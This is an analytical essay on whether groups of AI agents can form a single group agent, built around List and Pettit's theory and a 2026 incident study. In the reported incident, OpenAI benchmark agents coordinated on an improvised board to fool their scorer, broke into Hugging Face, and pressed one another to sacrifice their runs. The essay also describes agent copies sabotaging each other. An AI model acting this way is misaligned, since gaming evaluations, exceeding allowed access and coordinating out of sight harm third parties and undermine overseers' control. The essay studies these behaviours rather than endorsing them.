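# When to treat a group of AI agents as one agent: evaluation, goals and responsibility under uncertainty

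## What makes a collective of AI agents a borderline case

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model like those behind chatbots, given tools and instructions so it can take a series of actions towards a task. Developers now run agents in groups of a dozen or a thousand, and agents that work for different people increasingly interact in shared codebases and markets. Two or more agents whose actions affect one another form an AI collective, even if nobody designed them to work together.

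An aggregate is a collective whose members act but which does not itself act, such as a crowd in a street. A group agent is a collective that itself has goals, represents its surroundings, and acts on those goals and representations. Many philosophers and most legal systems think a company is like this, with aims of its own that it acts on. Borderline collectives meet only some of the conditions for group agency, or meet them only in part, so informed people disagree about them. Safety evaluators, incident investigators and courts sometimes have to decide how to treat such a collective before that disagreement is resolved.

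### Ways of joining agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, formally define a single agent as having a language model that reasons, a set of tool calls it can make, a memory, and a rule for choosing its next action from its history. The agent acts, observes the result, adds both to its history and chooses again. A system counts as one agent if all its perceiving, planning and acting runs through one such loop under one copy of the model, even when the model criticises its own work. Two loops that exchange messages make a multi-agent system. This definition counts running processes and leaves open whether several processes could make up one agent in the sense that matters to an evaluator or a judge.

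The simplest way to join agents is a fixed pipeline, in which the developer, rather than the agents, sets the order of the steps beforehand. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide for developers from the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a customer-support desk. One agent drafts a reply, and another checks it against the product documentation and the house style. If the second agent finds a fault, it names the fault and sends the draft back. This repeats until the draft passes or the loop reaches its limit.

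An orchestrator has more discretion. It is a lead agent that receives the task, divides it, hands the parts to sub-agents and combines their results. A sub-agent usually ends after delivering its result. All information passes through the lead, which is a weakness. If a sub-agent checking security finds a flaw that matters to the one checking the software's architecture, the lead has to notice the connection and pass the finding on. Details often go missing after several such handoffs.

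Peers that share a channel have no lead agent. Each reads from a common database, file store or forum, acts on what it finds and posts the result there. The work can continue after the loss of any one agent, but agents can also keep replying to each other without making progress until a budget runs out. Anthropic points out that real systems often mix these forms, for instance by using an orchestrator for the overall job and a shared store for one part of it.

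How agents are organized makes a large difference to how the group performs. Kim and colleagues compared 260 configurations while holding prompts, tools and computing budgets constant. Compared with a single agent, teams ranged from 81% better, on financial analysis under a central coordinator, to 70% worse, on step-by-step planning by agents working independently. Independent agents whose outputs the system merely pooled amplified errors about 17-fold, and a coordinator that checked the work cut this to about fourfold. So a collective can have properties that nobody would find by studying its members one at a time. Such properties fall far short of making it an agent, since traffic jams have them too.

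### List's three conditions

The most widely used account of what more it takes comes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose book *Group Agency* appeared in 2011. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions that any agent must meet:

- It has representational states, which encode how it takes things to be.
- It has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be.
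- It can interact with its environment on the basis of these states, so as to pursue its goals in line with its beliefs.

Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and goes to the kitchen meets all three conditions. None of the conditions requires a brain or a body, and List thinks that animals, robots and organised groups can all qualify as agents.

Most groups do not qualify as agents. In *Q&A*, List told Franklin and Rachman (2026) that a crowd flowing through a public space may have emergent properties, but it has no picture of its surroundings and no goal, whereas corporations and states are organised to have both. Cooperation alone does not make a group an agent. When workers strike, or villagers together provide a public good, List holds that the agents are still the individual people, even if they share an intention. But a firm whose directors disagree over strategy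 can still be an agent if its overall behaviour makes sense only as the pursuit of a goal.

List argues that "Microsoft intends to increase profits" is more than a metaphor or shorthand for the intentions of its managers. Economists model firms as agents, and scholars of international relations do the same with states, because they cannot otherwise make sense of what firms and states do. If science cannot explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, List reasons, we have a provisional reason to think that it has the property. A sceptic can reject this second step, since a description can be useful without being true. But the argument does set a sensible burden of proof, because it implies that anyone who calls an AI collective a group agent should be able to point to behaviour that the separate goals of its members don't explain.

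Pettit sets a stricter test than List, arguing in *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* that in practice only evidence of dealings with others can establish that a group is an agent. He adds that the group agents we recognise can all make contracts and commitments. A thousand software agents that worked together towards a goal but never, as a group, dealt with anyone else might meet List's conditions and fail Pettit's test. Some disagreements about borderline collectives will therefore be about which standard to use, and more logs or experiments would not settle them.

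### How a group's view can part from its members' views

List and Pettit say that only organised groups can be agents, and their reason is partly mathematical. The standard illustration, which List sets out in *Paradoxes*, is a court of three judges hearing a breach-of-contract case. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if they had a contractual duty not to do a certain thing and did it.

| | Was there a duty? | Did the defendant do it? | Is the defendant liable? |
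|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority view is not, because most judges accept that there was a duty, most accept that the defendant broke it, and most deny liability. If the court votes only on the final question, the defendant wins by two to one. If it votes on the two premises and derives the verdict from them, the defendant loses, although two of the three judges think this verdict is wrong. If there were a third premise and each judge rejected a different one, voting on the premises would produce a verdict that all three judges reject.

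The same problem can arise outside law. In *Collective Wisdom*, List gives the example of three air pollution experts who vote on whether particle levels exceed a threshold, whether exceeding it would raise the risk of lung disease, and whether residents face a raised risk. A majority can answer yes to each of the first two questions and no to the third.

Other rules besides majority voting can also produce inconsistent group judgments. List and Franz Dietrich proved a theorem that covers every rule for turning individual judgments on connected questions into group judgments. Suppose a rule must accept any combination of views in which each member is consistent, answer every question, and settle each question in the same way, based only on the members' views on that question. Then it guarantees consistent group judgments only if the group always copies one fixed member or always contradicts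 one fixed member.

A group that wants to be consistent without a dictator has to give up something else. It can require supermajorities and accept that it will sometimes have no view. The three pollution experts, for example, would have no view on any of their questions if they required more than two-thirds. It can hope that discussion brings its members' opinions into line, which sometimes happens. Or it can let its answer to one question depend on its answers to others, as the court does when it votes on premises. List and Pettit argue in *Group Agency and Supervenience* (2006) that a rational group's view on a question cannot in general be a function of its members' views on that question alone, but has to depend on their whole sets of views. They therefore think a group agent needs organisation that a crowd lacks, such as a voting procedure, a protocol for deliberation or a constitution,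 to keep its attitudes consistent as they accumulate.

The same arithmetic applies when three software agents review a proposed change to a program, under a rule that blocks any change that both touches the login code and lacks a test. The first agent finds both faults. The second finds only that the change touches the login code, and the third finds only that a test is missing. If the system counts the agents' recommendations, the change passes by two votes to one. If it counts their findings on each fault and then applies the rule, it blocks the change, because two agents found each fault. An investigator who had read everything the agents wrote would still need to read the few lines of code that combine their votes to know what the collective would do.

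Consistent judgments bear only on the condition about representation, so they are not enough to make a group an agent. In *Collective Wisdom*, List calls groups that get this far "proto-agents" and suggests expert panels and the rate-setting committees of central banks as candidates. Quite a few AI collectives may be proto-agents too.

### Falling between the clear cases

A collective can fall short of full group agency by meeting the conditions only partly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a team of 45 agents that searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws and found 266. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them could post to one forum. They reviewed each other's findings, built themselves tools and came to specialise in different kinds of flaw. In some ways the team looks like one agent, since the forum gave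 its members something like a common picture of the work and their division of labour looks like organisation. But each agent received the goal separately, in an identical prompt, and no agent's search depended on another's, so a miss by one did not harm the rest. On the parts of the code where the team could be compared with unconnected agents, it did about as well for the same amount of computation, which suggests that much of what it achieved can be explained without a group agent.

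Representation can also come in degrees. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option, but the full set of facts, some known to only one agent each, favoured the better one. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running the Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models between 17% and 36%. Members of those weaker groups had the necessary facts between them, but the groups mostly failed to use them. By contrast, in *AI: the swarm is here*, the physicist Andrea Baronchelli saw "a form of collective cognition" in the pooled memory and discoveries of the agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The phrase refers to what a system can know and do together, so it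 covers representation and action but leaves open whether the group had a goal.

Goals are harder to attribute, and where they lie depends on how the collective is organized. When an orchestrator directs the other agents, the plan and the aim may simply be the orchestrator's. In the theorem's terms the orchestrator is a dictator, and it can be more natural to call the system one agent with elaborate tools than a group agent. In a pipeline, the overall aim may exist only in the mind of the developer who fixed the steps. The question is least settled for a group of peers, because no single agent holds the aim for the rest.

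A collective can also be a borderline case because its unity changes over time. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. They took each other for saboteurs and fought, killing rival processes and locking accounts. In many runs they then worked out what had happened, cleaned up and agreed to a truce. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended this way. The collective went from open conflict to a common policy within four hours. By List's standard, a truce is probably just joint action, like a strike, but the case shows how much a description of a collective can depend on when it is made.

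Some collectives exist for only one task. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, set 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. Over nearly 2,000 sessions without active human intervention, they worked on shared code and produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes 1,000 agents that shared a database and reproduced a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. During its task, such a team has a record of how things stand, an aim, and the means to pursue it. It may have no aim beyond that task, whereas a corporation that finishes one project turns to the next. List's conditions include no minimum lifespan or range of goals. A reader who thinks agency requires neither could call the compiler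 team a group agent for as long as it lasted, though someone with the corporation in mind would hesitate.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, build such differences of degree into the concept of agency. They list seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. Each can be more or less developed, so every system has a profile, and a robot vacuum cleaner's shows low levels of these capacities. They add that an organised group may both consist of agents and be capable of agency in its own right. A profile describes the compiler team more accurately than a yes or no on whether it is an agent, but a court that needs a yes or no would still have to decide which to give.

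A collective is harder to classify when its members are alike, because similarity can be mistaken for unity. When Anthropic started 30 copies of one model at once on a shared programming project, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. They hadn't agreed on it, but they were the same model in nearly the same situation. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers whether seventeen running copies of Claude are one agent or seventeen. It proposes counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, and warns that two copies may behave alike while pursuing different goals. Sharing a resource is no better evidence of unity. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) gave several users an agent each and had the agents share things like a budget or a group food order. In all four test settings, the group did worse than a single agent serving everyone, which suggests that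 these collectives are close to being mere aggregates.

A collective of AI agents may have no designer whose intentions could help decide whether it is one agent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies List and Pettit's theory to future AI collectives such as fully automated corporations, and says they might emerge from markets in AI services as well as from deliberate planning. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) raises the possibility that simpler systems could inadvertently form a "super-agent" with goals that none of them has.

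### Three questions about a borderline collective

People dealing with a collective of AI agents mostly want to know what to test, what its goals are and who is responsible for what it does. It is disputed whether a collective that counts as one agent for one of these questions must count as one agent for all three.

Safety evaluators have usually asked whether a single model behaves well. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, calls this the wrong scale for a world in which agents constantly interact. Testing the collective instead is more expensive and requires someone to define where it begins and ends.

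A collective of AI agents may have no goals of its own, only those of its members. If it does have goals, they could differ from anything in the members' instructions, in which case reading those instructions would be falsely reassuring.

The question of who is responsible for a collective of AI agents becomes pressing after something has gone wrong. Corporate liability offers one model, since the law can hold a company liable even when it can hold none of its employees liable. But a company has assets and an address, which a collective of AI agents may lack. Srinivasan (2026) points out that liability rules written for a single AI agent do not cover how to divide responsibility when agents from several developers combine and no person has authorised the combination.

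## A test case: the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

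The trouble began because some tasks were unintentionally impossible, with flaws that gave no route to the flag. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI counted 198 tasks out of 898 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help where other agents could read it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. They soon worked out how to produce any flag without doing the task, but they believed that the scorer would check their method and fail them. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had no such check, and submitting the flags would have worked. The agents spent days trying to get past the check they expected, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how the scoring worked.

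### The limits of the investigation

Nearly everything outsiders know about how these agents worked together comes from the three investigators, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and almost all the data they saw dates from July 7 or later. Agents had used improvised message boards during training since May, and some went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13, but the agreed scope left out both. It also left out how the behaviour arose in training, which bears on whether each agent was ready to cooperate before it joined the group or became so through it.

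OpenAI could redact anything not already public. It withheld some figures and allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the investigators' private report. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what they flag in the text.

A more serious problem for judging whether this was one agent is that the investigators delegated most of their reading of the records to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that same model, and nearly all the rest ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released. The analysing agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that this may have made the activity seem more coordinated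 than it was. They also searched every transcript for team structures, but didn't have time to absorb much of what they found.

### Evidence for one agent

From the evening of July 9 until the attack began, most of the activity on the board was joint work on ways to fool the scorer that would help agents with many different tasks. The investigators believe the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. In some experiments an agent risked ending its own run, so the result was useful only if other agents were there to receive it. But the group never found the general method it was looking for, and the investigators could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

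The agents also divided the work. About ten hours after the first message, the agent that had started the board met a newer agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget, and handed over its notes. The newer agent became the main coordinator, although no human had put it in charge. It sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

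The agents developed rules to avoid interfering with each other. They marked shared resources with an owner, and they posted HOLD, STOP or VETO to halt an action. In one case a shared file disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. Another agent looked up what agents had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when no one vetoed. The owner later thanked it. In another case an agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent dropped the plan, even though both were working from a system that agents had broken into.

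The most striking evidence is that agents risked failing their own tasks for what they called the "collective". Some looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer for risky experiments. One volunteer hesitated, wrote in its reasoning that "We should obey collective", and seems to have gone ahead after another agent told it to honour its commitment. But many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing a flag obtained through cheating. One that still had a very large budget judged that its chances were "maybe already near zero" and that the sacrifice was therefore rational. The agent that had invented one type of risky experiment prepared to run it on itself, then decided that the risk to its own task was too great and cancelled it minutes before finishing. So the agents did give weight to the group's interests, but often when they thought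 they had little to lose.

Finally, the agents acted together. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90% joined in, some perhaps only briefly. Hundreds changed course within hours on July 11, after one agent posted a way in and another confirmed that it worked.

### Evidence for many agents

That near-unanimity may have a simpler explanation. Most of these agents were copies of one model in much the same predicament, reading the same news, so they may simply have reacted alike. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classifier look for the reasons that 100 agents gave in their reasoning when they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

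| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the agent's task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

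The investigators did not check these classifications carefully. If they are right, most agents joined because they wanted something for their own tasks, and a minority joined because another agent had asked or because it would help the others. Each agent had its own task and its own score, and one agent's pass did not count toward another's score. But the investigators saw no sign that agents left the shared work to others while enjoying its benefits, as self-interested members of a group might.

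No single agent directed the group, either. The main coordinator sent only about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Its share fell from about 20% on July 9 to about 5% by July 11, although these estimates combine two ways of counting assignments. Other agents were the main organisers of the attack itself.

The agents also came into conflict. Some ignored others' holds, and one agent, finding that another had overwritten its work despite its HOLD, wondered whether the culprit was "reckless or malign". Another announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and by the end of July 13 at least 19 had published signing keys. Human organisations have conflicts too, so conflict alone does not rule out a group agent. But organisations normally have some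 way to settle them, while the agents on the board had only habits that each could follow or ignore.

Around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, probably because some outside process had ended their runs. They included all eleven that the analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Activity had already dropped sharply by the time Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13. This drop is weaker evidence against a group agent than it looks, because a company that lost most of its staff overnight would also falter. Stronger evidence is that the group could not replace its own members. It grew when OpenAI launched more agents and shrank when their runs ended. Some of its practices did outlast the agents that invented them, since later agents rediscovered the board after July 13 and adopted the practice of signing messages.

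### List's conditions applied

The group partly met List's condition about representation. When some agents' working environments restarted without warning, others collected reports, proposed memory errors as the cause, and abandoned that idea as counterexamples came in. The group was using the board to keep and correct a picture of its surroundings. But it had no procedure for settling what it believed as a whole. Some agents thought that Hugging Face might host the programs they had to attack, while the main coordinator considered this unlikely but worth checking, so we can only report what individual agents believed about it.

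The condition about goals is harder to judge. Hundreds of agents pursued a general way to pass impossible tasks, but each agent with such a task had its own reason to want one. List's argument requires behaviour that the members' separate goals do not explain. The best candidate is that agents helped each other somewhat to their own disadvantage, but they would also have done this if each agent separately wanted to help its peers. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and believes that their habit of improvising other channels came from this training.

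OpenAI lists messages that led agents to deviate from their goals among the factors behind the incident. A forum comment, *no amount of cooperation philosophy is going to save us*, therefore takes this argument too far when it claims that no group dynamic caused the attack, which was "just what each individual wanted". *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests that a model infers what it is partly from how others treat it, so an agent addressed as a member of a swarm starts to act like one and sends similar messages in turn. If this happened here, nobody could have predicted the attack from the agents' original instructions alone. But the resulting goals might still belong to the individual agents, and finding out would require a formal test of group goals. On the present evidence, the group met this condition at most in part.

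Of the three conditions, the group most clearly met the one about action. It responded to a discovery by redirecting hundreds of agents, and it divided the attack into specialised "lanes". But each agent decided for itself whether to take part, and at least one judged the activity malicious and stayed out. Saying that the group acted on its own goals and beliefs, rather than that its members acted on shared information, assumes that it also met the other two conditions.

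*Five elements of group agency* (2023) sets a stricter standard, under which the group was not an agent. It requires a group agent to have an authorised spokesperson or a constructed voice through which it can make and honour commitments. Agents on the board made commitments to one another, but no agent had the authority to commit them all.

### Swarm, tribe or "Board"

Descriptions of the incident differ on how organised the agents were. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a "sprawling hierarchy" and a "new boss" who assigned jobs across the swarm. There was a boss, but it issued only a tenth of the orders, and its share was falling, so "sprawling hierarchy" suggests more central control than the boss had.

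Michael Morris, who studies how groups form shared norms, rejects the word "swarm" for these agents in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* (2026). In a swarm, he explains, each member responds to its neighbours, as ants follow a scent, without a leader or shared script. He sees the agents as a tribe, held together by common knowledge, norms, ideals that call for sacrifice, and lasting institutions. The distinction matters in practice because a few compromised members can lead a whole swarm astray. The board's rules, volunteers and handover of notes fit his description of a tribe better than that of a swarm.

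Morris also claims that these features emerged in the same order as in human evolution, with norms first, then sacrifice, then continuity over time. The order is less clear in the record, where the founding agent passed its notes to a successor on the first morning, around the time the first agents were running risky experiments for the others. Also, a tribe, like a group of strikers, isn't necessarily a group agent.

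The agents' vocabulary is also weaker evidence that they formed a single agent than it seems. Words like "veto", "owner" and "sacrifice" came from the human writing on which the models trained. *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* calls such language a possible "operative fiction", a story that an agent's behaviour depends on even though it wrongly explains why the behaviour works. An agent may therefore obey the collective because it reasons that it should, even if no collective exists.

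In *The Hermon Moment*, the philosopher Alexei Grinbaum (2026) distinguishes the message board, a piece of infrastructure, from "the Board", the social order that agents created by using it. Grinbaum concludes that the Board was more than an aggregate but less than a corporate agent. It outlasted individual agents, had different roles, and gave its members reasons to act. Agents copied a convention because others used it, and agents that arrived later found it already in force as a rule. But the Board's membership kept changing, it had no unified way of making decisions, and the main coordinator was not the "sovereign author" of what it did.

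The title refers to an ancient Jewish story in which two hundred angels swear an oath on Mount Hermon that unites them behind one plan. No such oath appears in the agents' records. Grinbaum expects people to invent one anyway, by retelling thousands of small exchanges as a single moment when the agents became one. He warns that casting the collective as the villain can draw attention away from the people who built and supervised the agents.

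Grinbaum's description fits the record better than its rivals do, though it rests on exchanges that AI analysts selected, and he grants that nobody knows how typical those exchanges are. He compares the Board's hold over its members to that of queues and markets, which constrain the people in them without having goals, so he could be right about the Board even if it was never an agent.

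## Settling what the classification is for

An evaluator, a forecaster and a court would each want to know whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face were one agent, but for different reasons. The evaluator has to decide whether to test agents singly or together next time. The forecaster wants to predict what such a group would do with more time or better access. The court has to decide who is responsible for the break-in. Purpose-relative classification lets the answer depend on its use, so the same group might count as one agent for the evaluator and as hundreds for the court. The alternative is to decide once whether the group was one agent and give everyone the same answer.

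An imagined case in *How to Count AIs* suggests why one way of grouping agents may not be enough. In 2030 a user lets an AI agent speed up a home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which bring in models from other companies. Three months later the FBI comes to the user's door because something in the chain used a defence contractor's network. The law would then need two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification ties each act to a human who may have to answer for it. An investigator could do this without knowing how many agents there were, as long as different people's AIs were kept apart. "Thick" identification sorts the AIs into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the unit that did the harm.

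### The realist case for one answer

List and Pettit are realists about group agents. They think a group's organisation either makes it an agent or doesn't, and that our practices should follow that fact. According to LSE's *Now available* (2011), an announcement of their book *Group Agency*, whether a group is an agent determines both how we should explain what companies, churches and states do and whether we should hold them responsible. A review of the book points out that List and Pettit also accept that all explanations of the social world should be in terms of individuals and their properties, so their realism doesn't require a mysterious extra mind.

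In *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, Pettit rejects three views on which group agents are fictions: that talk of a group's aims is metaphor, that the agency belongs to some other individual or set of individuals, and that social theory can do without group agents. He is defending the general claim that some groups are agents, so he could still accept one of these views about a particular AI collective. The second may fit an orchestrator's team, because the agency may be the orchestrator's. The third is a serious possibility for the agents on the message board, most of which seem to have joined the attack for the sake of their own tasks.

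Realism's practical strength is that a group with goals will pursue them whatever a regulator calls it. Suppose a network of agents would work around the removal of any one member. An evaluator who classifies it as many agents, because testing them one at a time is cheaper, will be wrong about what happens when an operator shuts one down.

Critics doubt that organisation produces agents as reliably as List and Pettit suggest, because members can behave strategically. In the case of the three judges, voting on the premises makes the defendant liable, although Judge 2 thinks this is wrong. Judge 2 can prevent it by insincerely voting that there was no duty. The court's official view would still be consistent, but one judge would have manipulated it, and anyone trying to predict the next verdict would do better to study the judges than the court. Similarly, if a review system counts findings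 rather than recommendations, a software agent that wants a change to pass can leave out a fault it has found. So before concluding that a group has a view of its own, investigators need to know whether its members report honestly as well as whether its decision procedure is good.

*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises a more basic objection from the philosopher Manuel Velasquez. He argues that an organisation's actions always originate in its members and that it has intentions only in an "as-if" sense. Sometimes we attribute intentions to it by analogy with people, and sometimes someone declares, as the law often does, that we are to deal with an entity as if it had them. If Velasquez is right, a court can treat a collective as one agent without finding that it is one, and a forecaster can learn nothing from the court's decision.

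A realist can still say that a collective is an agent without deciding whether to blame it or grant it rights. List distinguishes intentional agents, which pursue goals, from moral agents, which can also bear responsibility, and thinks an AI system could be the first without being the second. But a realist can't accept that the same collective is an agent when an evaluator asks and not when a judge does.

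### The pragmatist case for separate answers

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) ask which obligations it would be useful to give an AI in a particular context, and reject the search for a fact about what it really is that would settle the matter. Their subject is personhood, a status that a society confers, rather than agency. They define personhood as an "addressable bundle of obligations". The bundle contains what the entity owes others and what others owe it. It is addressable if people can identify the entity, communicate with it and make it bear the consequences of what it does.

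Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom showed in 1992 that communities divide the usual bundle of property rights, so that someone may have the right to use a piece of land but not to sell it. Leibo and colleagues think personhood can be divided in the same way, and already has been. Under maritime law, a ship can be a defendant. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 to improve governance where Māori and state legal traditions meet, which didn't require anyone to believe that the river could reason. An AI could likewise be subject to sanctions without having a vote.

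They sketch several bundles of rights and duties for AI systems. A "Chartered Autonomous Entity" would have rights to continue existing, own property and make contracts. In return, it would have to keep to its mandate, be transparent, avoid systemic harm and maintain itself. A temporary version would have no right to continue existing and would have to delete itself under stated conditions. Something like the temporary version might suit the 16 agents that wrote a compiler, since their collective had no purpose beyond the project.

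What counts as the "person" also depends on who is dealing with it. For a user who has built a relationship with an AI, the person is a model plus a chat history, while for a court assigning liability, it is everything needed to run the system and hold it to account, including its capital and registration.

Leibo and colleagues also describe a relational scheme for sanctioning members of a group without first deciding whether the group is one agent. It defines an agent's identity by its roles, such as which agent supervises it and which organisation it belongs to. When harm occurs, the agent directly responsible faces the heaviest sanction, its supervisors may get a lighter one, and peers that should have monitored it may go on probation together. Under what they call an individualist scheme, by contrast, each agent has a permanent identity, and the one that did the harm loses its registration.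 A regulator could apply the relational scheme to a network of peers, but it requires recorded roles and duties, which the improvised message board did not have.

Pragmatists still need some facts about agency. Leibo and colleagues want sanctions to deter, among other things, but fining a swarm deters nothing unless the fine sets back something the swarm is trying to achieve. They say the pressing question is whether it is useful to interact with an AI as if it had goals, rather than whether it "Truly" has them. For deterrence, the two questions are almost the same, because treating a system as if it had goals is useful only if it responds as a system with goals would. The questions differ more when the purpose is to trace an act to an owner, because the owner's identity doesn't depend on the AI's goals. In the most defensible kind of purpose-relative classification, therefore, the purpose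 determines which facts matter, and those facts determine the answer. A realist could accept much of this, but might object to using one word for all the answers.

### Agency relative to a frame of reference

There is also an argument from computer science that no answer is independent of purpose. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from a common definition of an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that checking any of these four properties requires first making a choice that the system does not dictate. They call the set of four choices a reference frame.

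Goals are the clearest case, because an observer can't tell from behaviour alone which goal a system has. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees perfectly fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees". In reinforcement learning, where a reward function scores each outcome, a function that scores every outcome zero is consistent with any behaviour. The observer therefore needs some further principle for separating meaningful goals from trivial ones.

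All four choices arise for the agents on the message board:

- **Boundary.** An investigator could draw it around each agent, around all the agents and the board, or around these plus the OpenAI systems that started and ended their runs. The group could not replace its own members if the boundary excludes those systems. If it includes them, the group could, but then its goal starts to look like OpenAI's.
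- **Source of action.** The attack may have begun with the agents or with the training that taught them to improvise channels, depending on which variables the investigator puts into the causal model.
- **Goal.** Getting past the scorer could count as one shared goal or as hundreds of similar ones.
- **Adaptation.** When hundreds of agents changed course on July 11, either the group adapted, or many copies of a fixed policy received the same new input.

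Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition and proof to later work. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, which may go too far. As they acknowledge, one could choose the frame that best predicts or explains the system, an idea they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. An answer that depends on a frame can still be right or wrong. A train passenger is at rest relative to the seat and moving relative to the track, and anyone can measure both. Likewise, two investigators who fix the same four choices can still find out that one of them is wrong about the group. But readers can't check a report's claim that a collective is "not an agent" unless the report states its frame.

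### What we want the concept to do

Changing a concept on purpose so that it does a job better is part of what philosophers call conceptual engineering, which Veluwenkamp, Hopster and colleagues, in *Socially Disruptive Technologies and Conceptual Engineering*, define as introducing, eliminating or revising words and concepts. Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, gives an influential account of how to go about it. Haslanger distinguishes three projects that can hide behind a question of the form "What is X?":

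- A conceptual project asks what our existing concept is.
- A descriptive project asks what kind of thing, if any, our use of the word actually tracks.
- An analytical project, which Haslanger later called ameliorative, asks what we want the concept for and which concept would serve that purpose best.

In the third project, neither ordinary usage nor empirical research settles the definition, because we have to decide which phenomenon the term should name. Haslanger's purpose was to fight injustice, but her method explicitly allows different definitions for different concerns.

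Testers want a concept of "agent" that they can use to decide what to include in a test, so that the result will hold once the system is in use. If they leave out something that shapes the system's behaviour, a pass is weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

Forecasters need to predict what a collective will do in untested conditions. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* gives the example of debate, a safety method in which AI agents argue against each other to help reveal the truth. The method depends on the debaters being real opponents. If they colluded, they would in effect be one agent pursuing some other objective, and anyone relying on the debate would need to know that.

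Courts mostly need someone who can answer a claim. Sometimes they also want to change how an AI behaves in future, which requires the thick identification described earlier.

### Three definitions and three collectives

A drafter of rules could write a definition for each of these jobs:

- **For testers:** a collective is one agent if testing its members one at a time would miss behaviour that matters to the decision.
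- **For forecasters:** a collective is one agent if assuming that the whole has a single goal predicts its response to new conditions better than assuming only that each member has its own.
- **For courts:** a collective is one agent if others can reliably reach it, it has something to lose, and it can change its conduct in response.

The table applies them to the customer-support pipeline with its drafter and checker, a network of peers sharing a message board, and a market of trading agents with different owners.

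| Is it one agent? | Pipeline | Peer network | Trading market |
|---|---|---|---|
| For testers | Usually yes | Yes | Yes |
| For forecasters | Usually no | Sometimes | Not unless the traders collude |
| For courts | No, but its operator can answer | Not unless the law gives it a separate status | No, but the owners and the exchange can answer |

The testers' definition counts nearly everything as one agent, including the market. That breadth is right for testing, because trading agents that are harmless alone can cause a crash together, which no test of a single trader would reveal. But it would be absurd to conclude that the market wanted to crash. The word "agent" is misleading here because it suggests that the market has goals. "Unit of evaluation", meaning whatever a safety test is run on, would cover the same cases without suggesting this.

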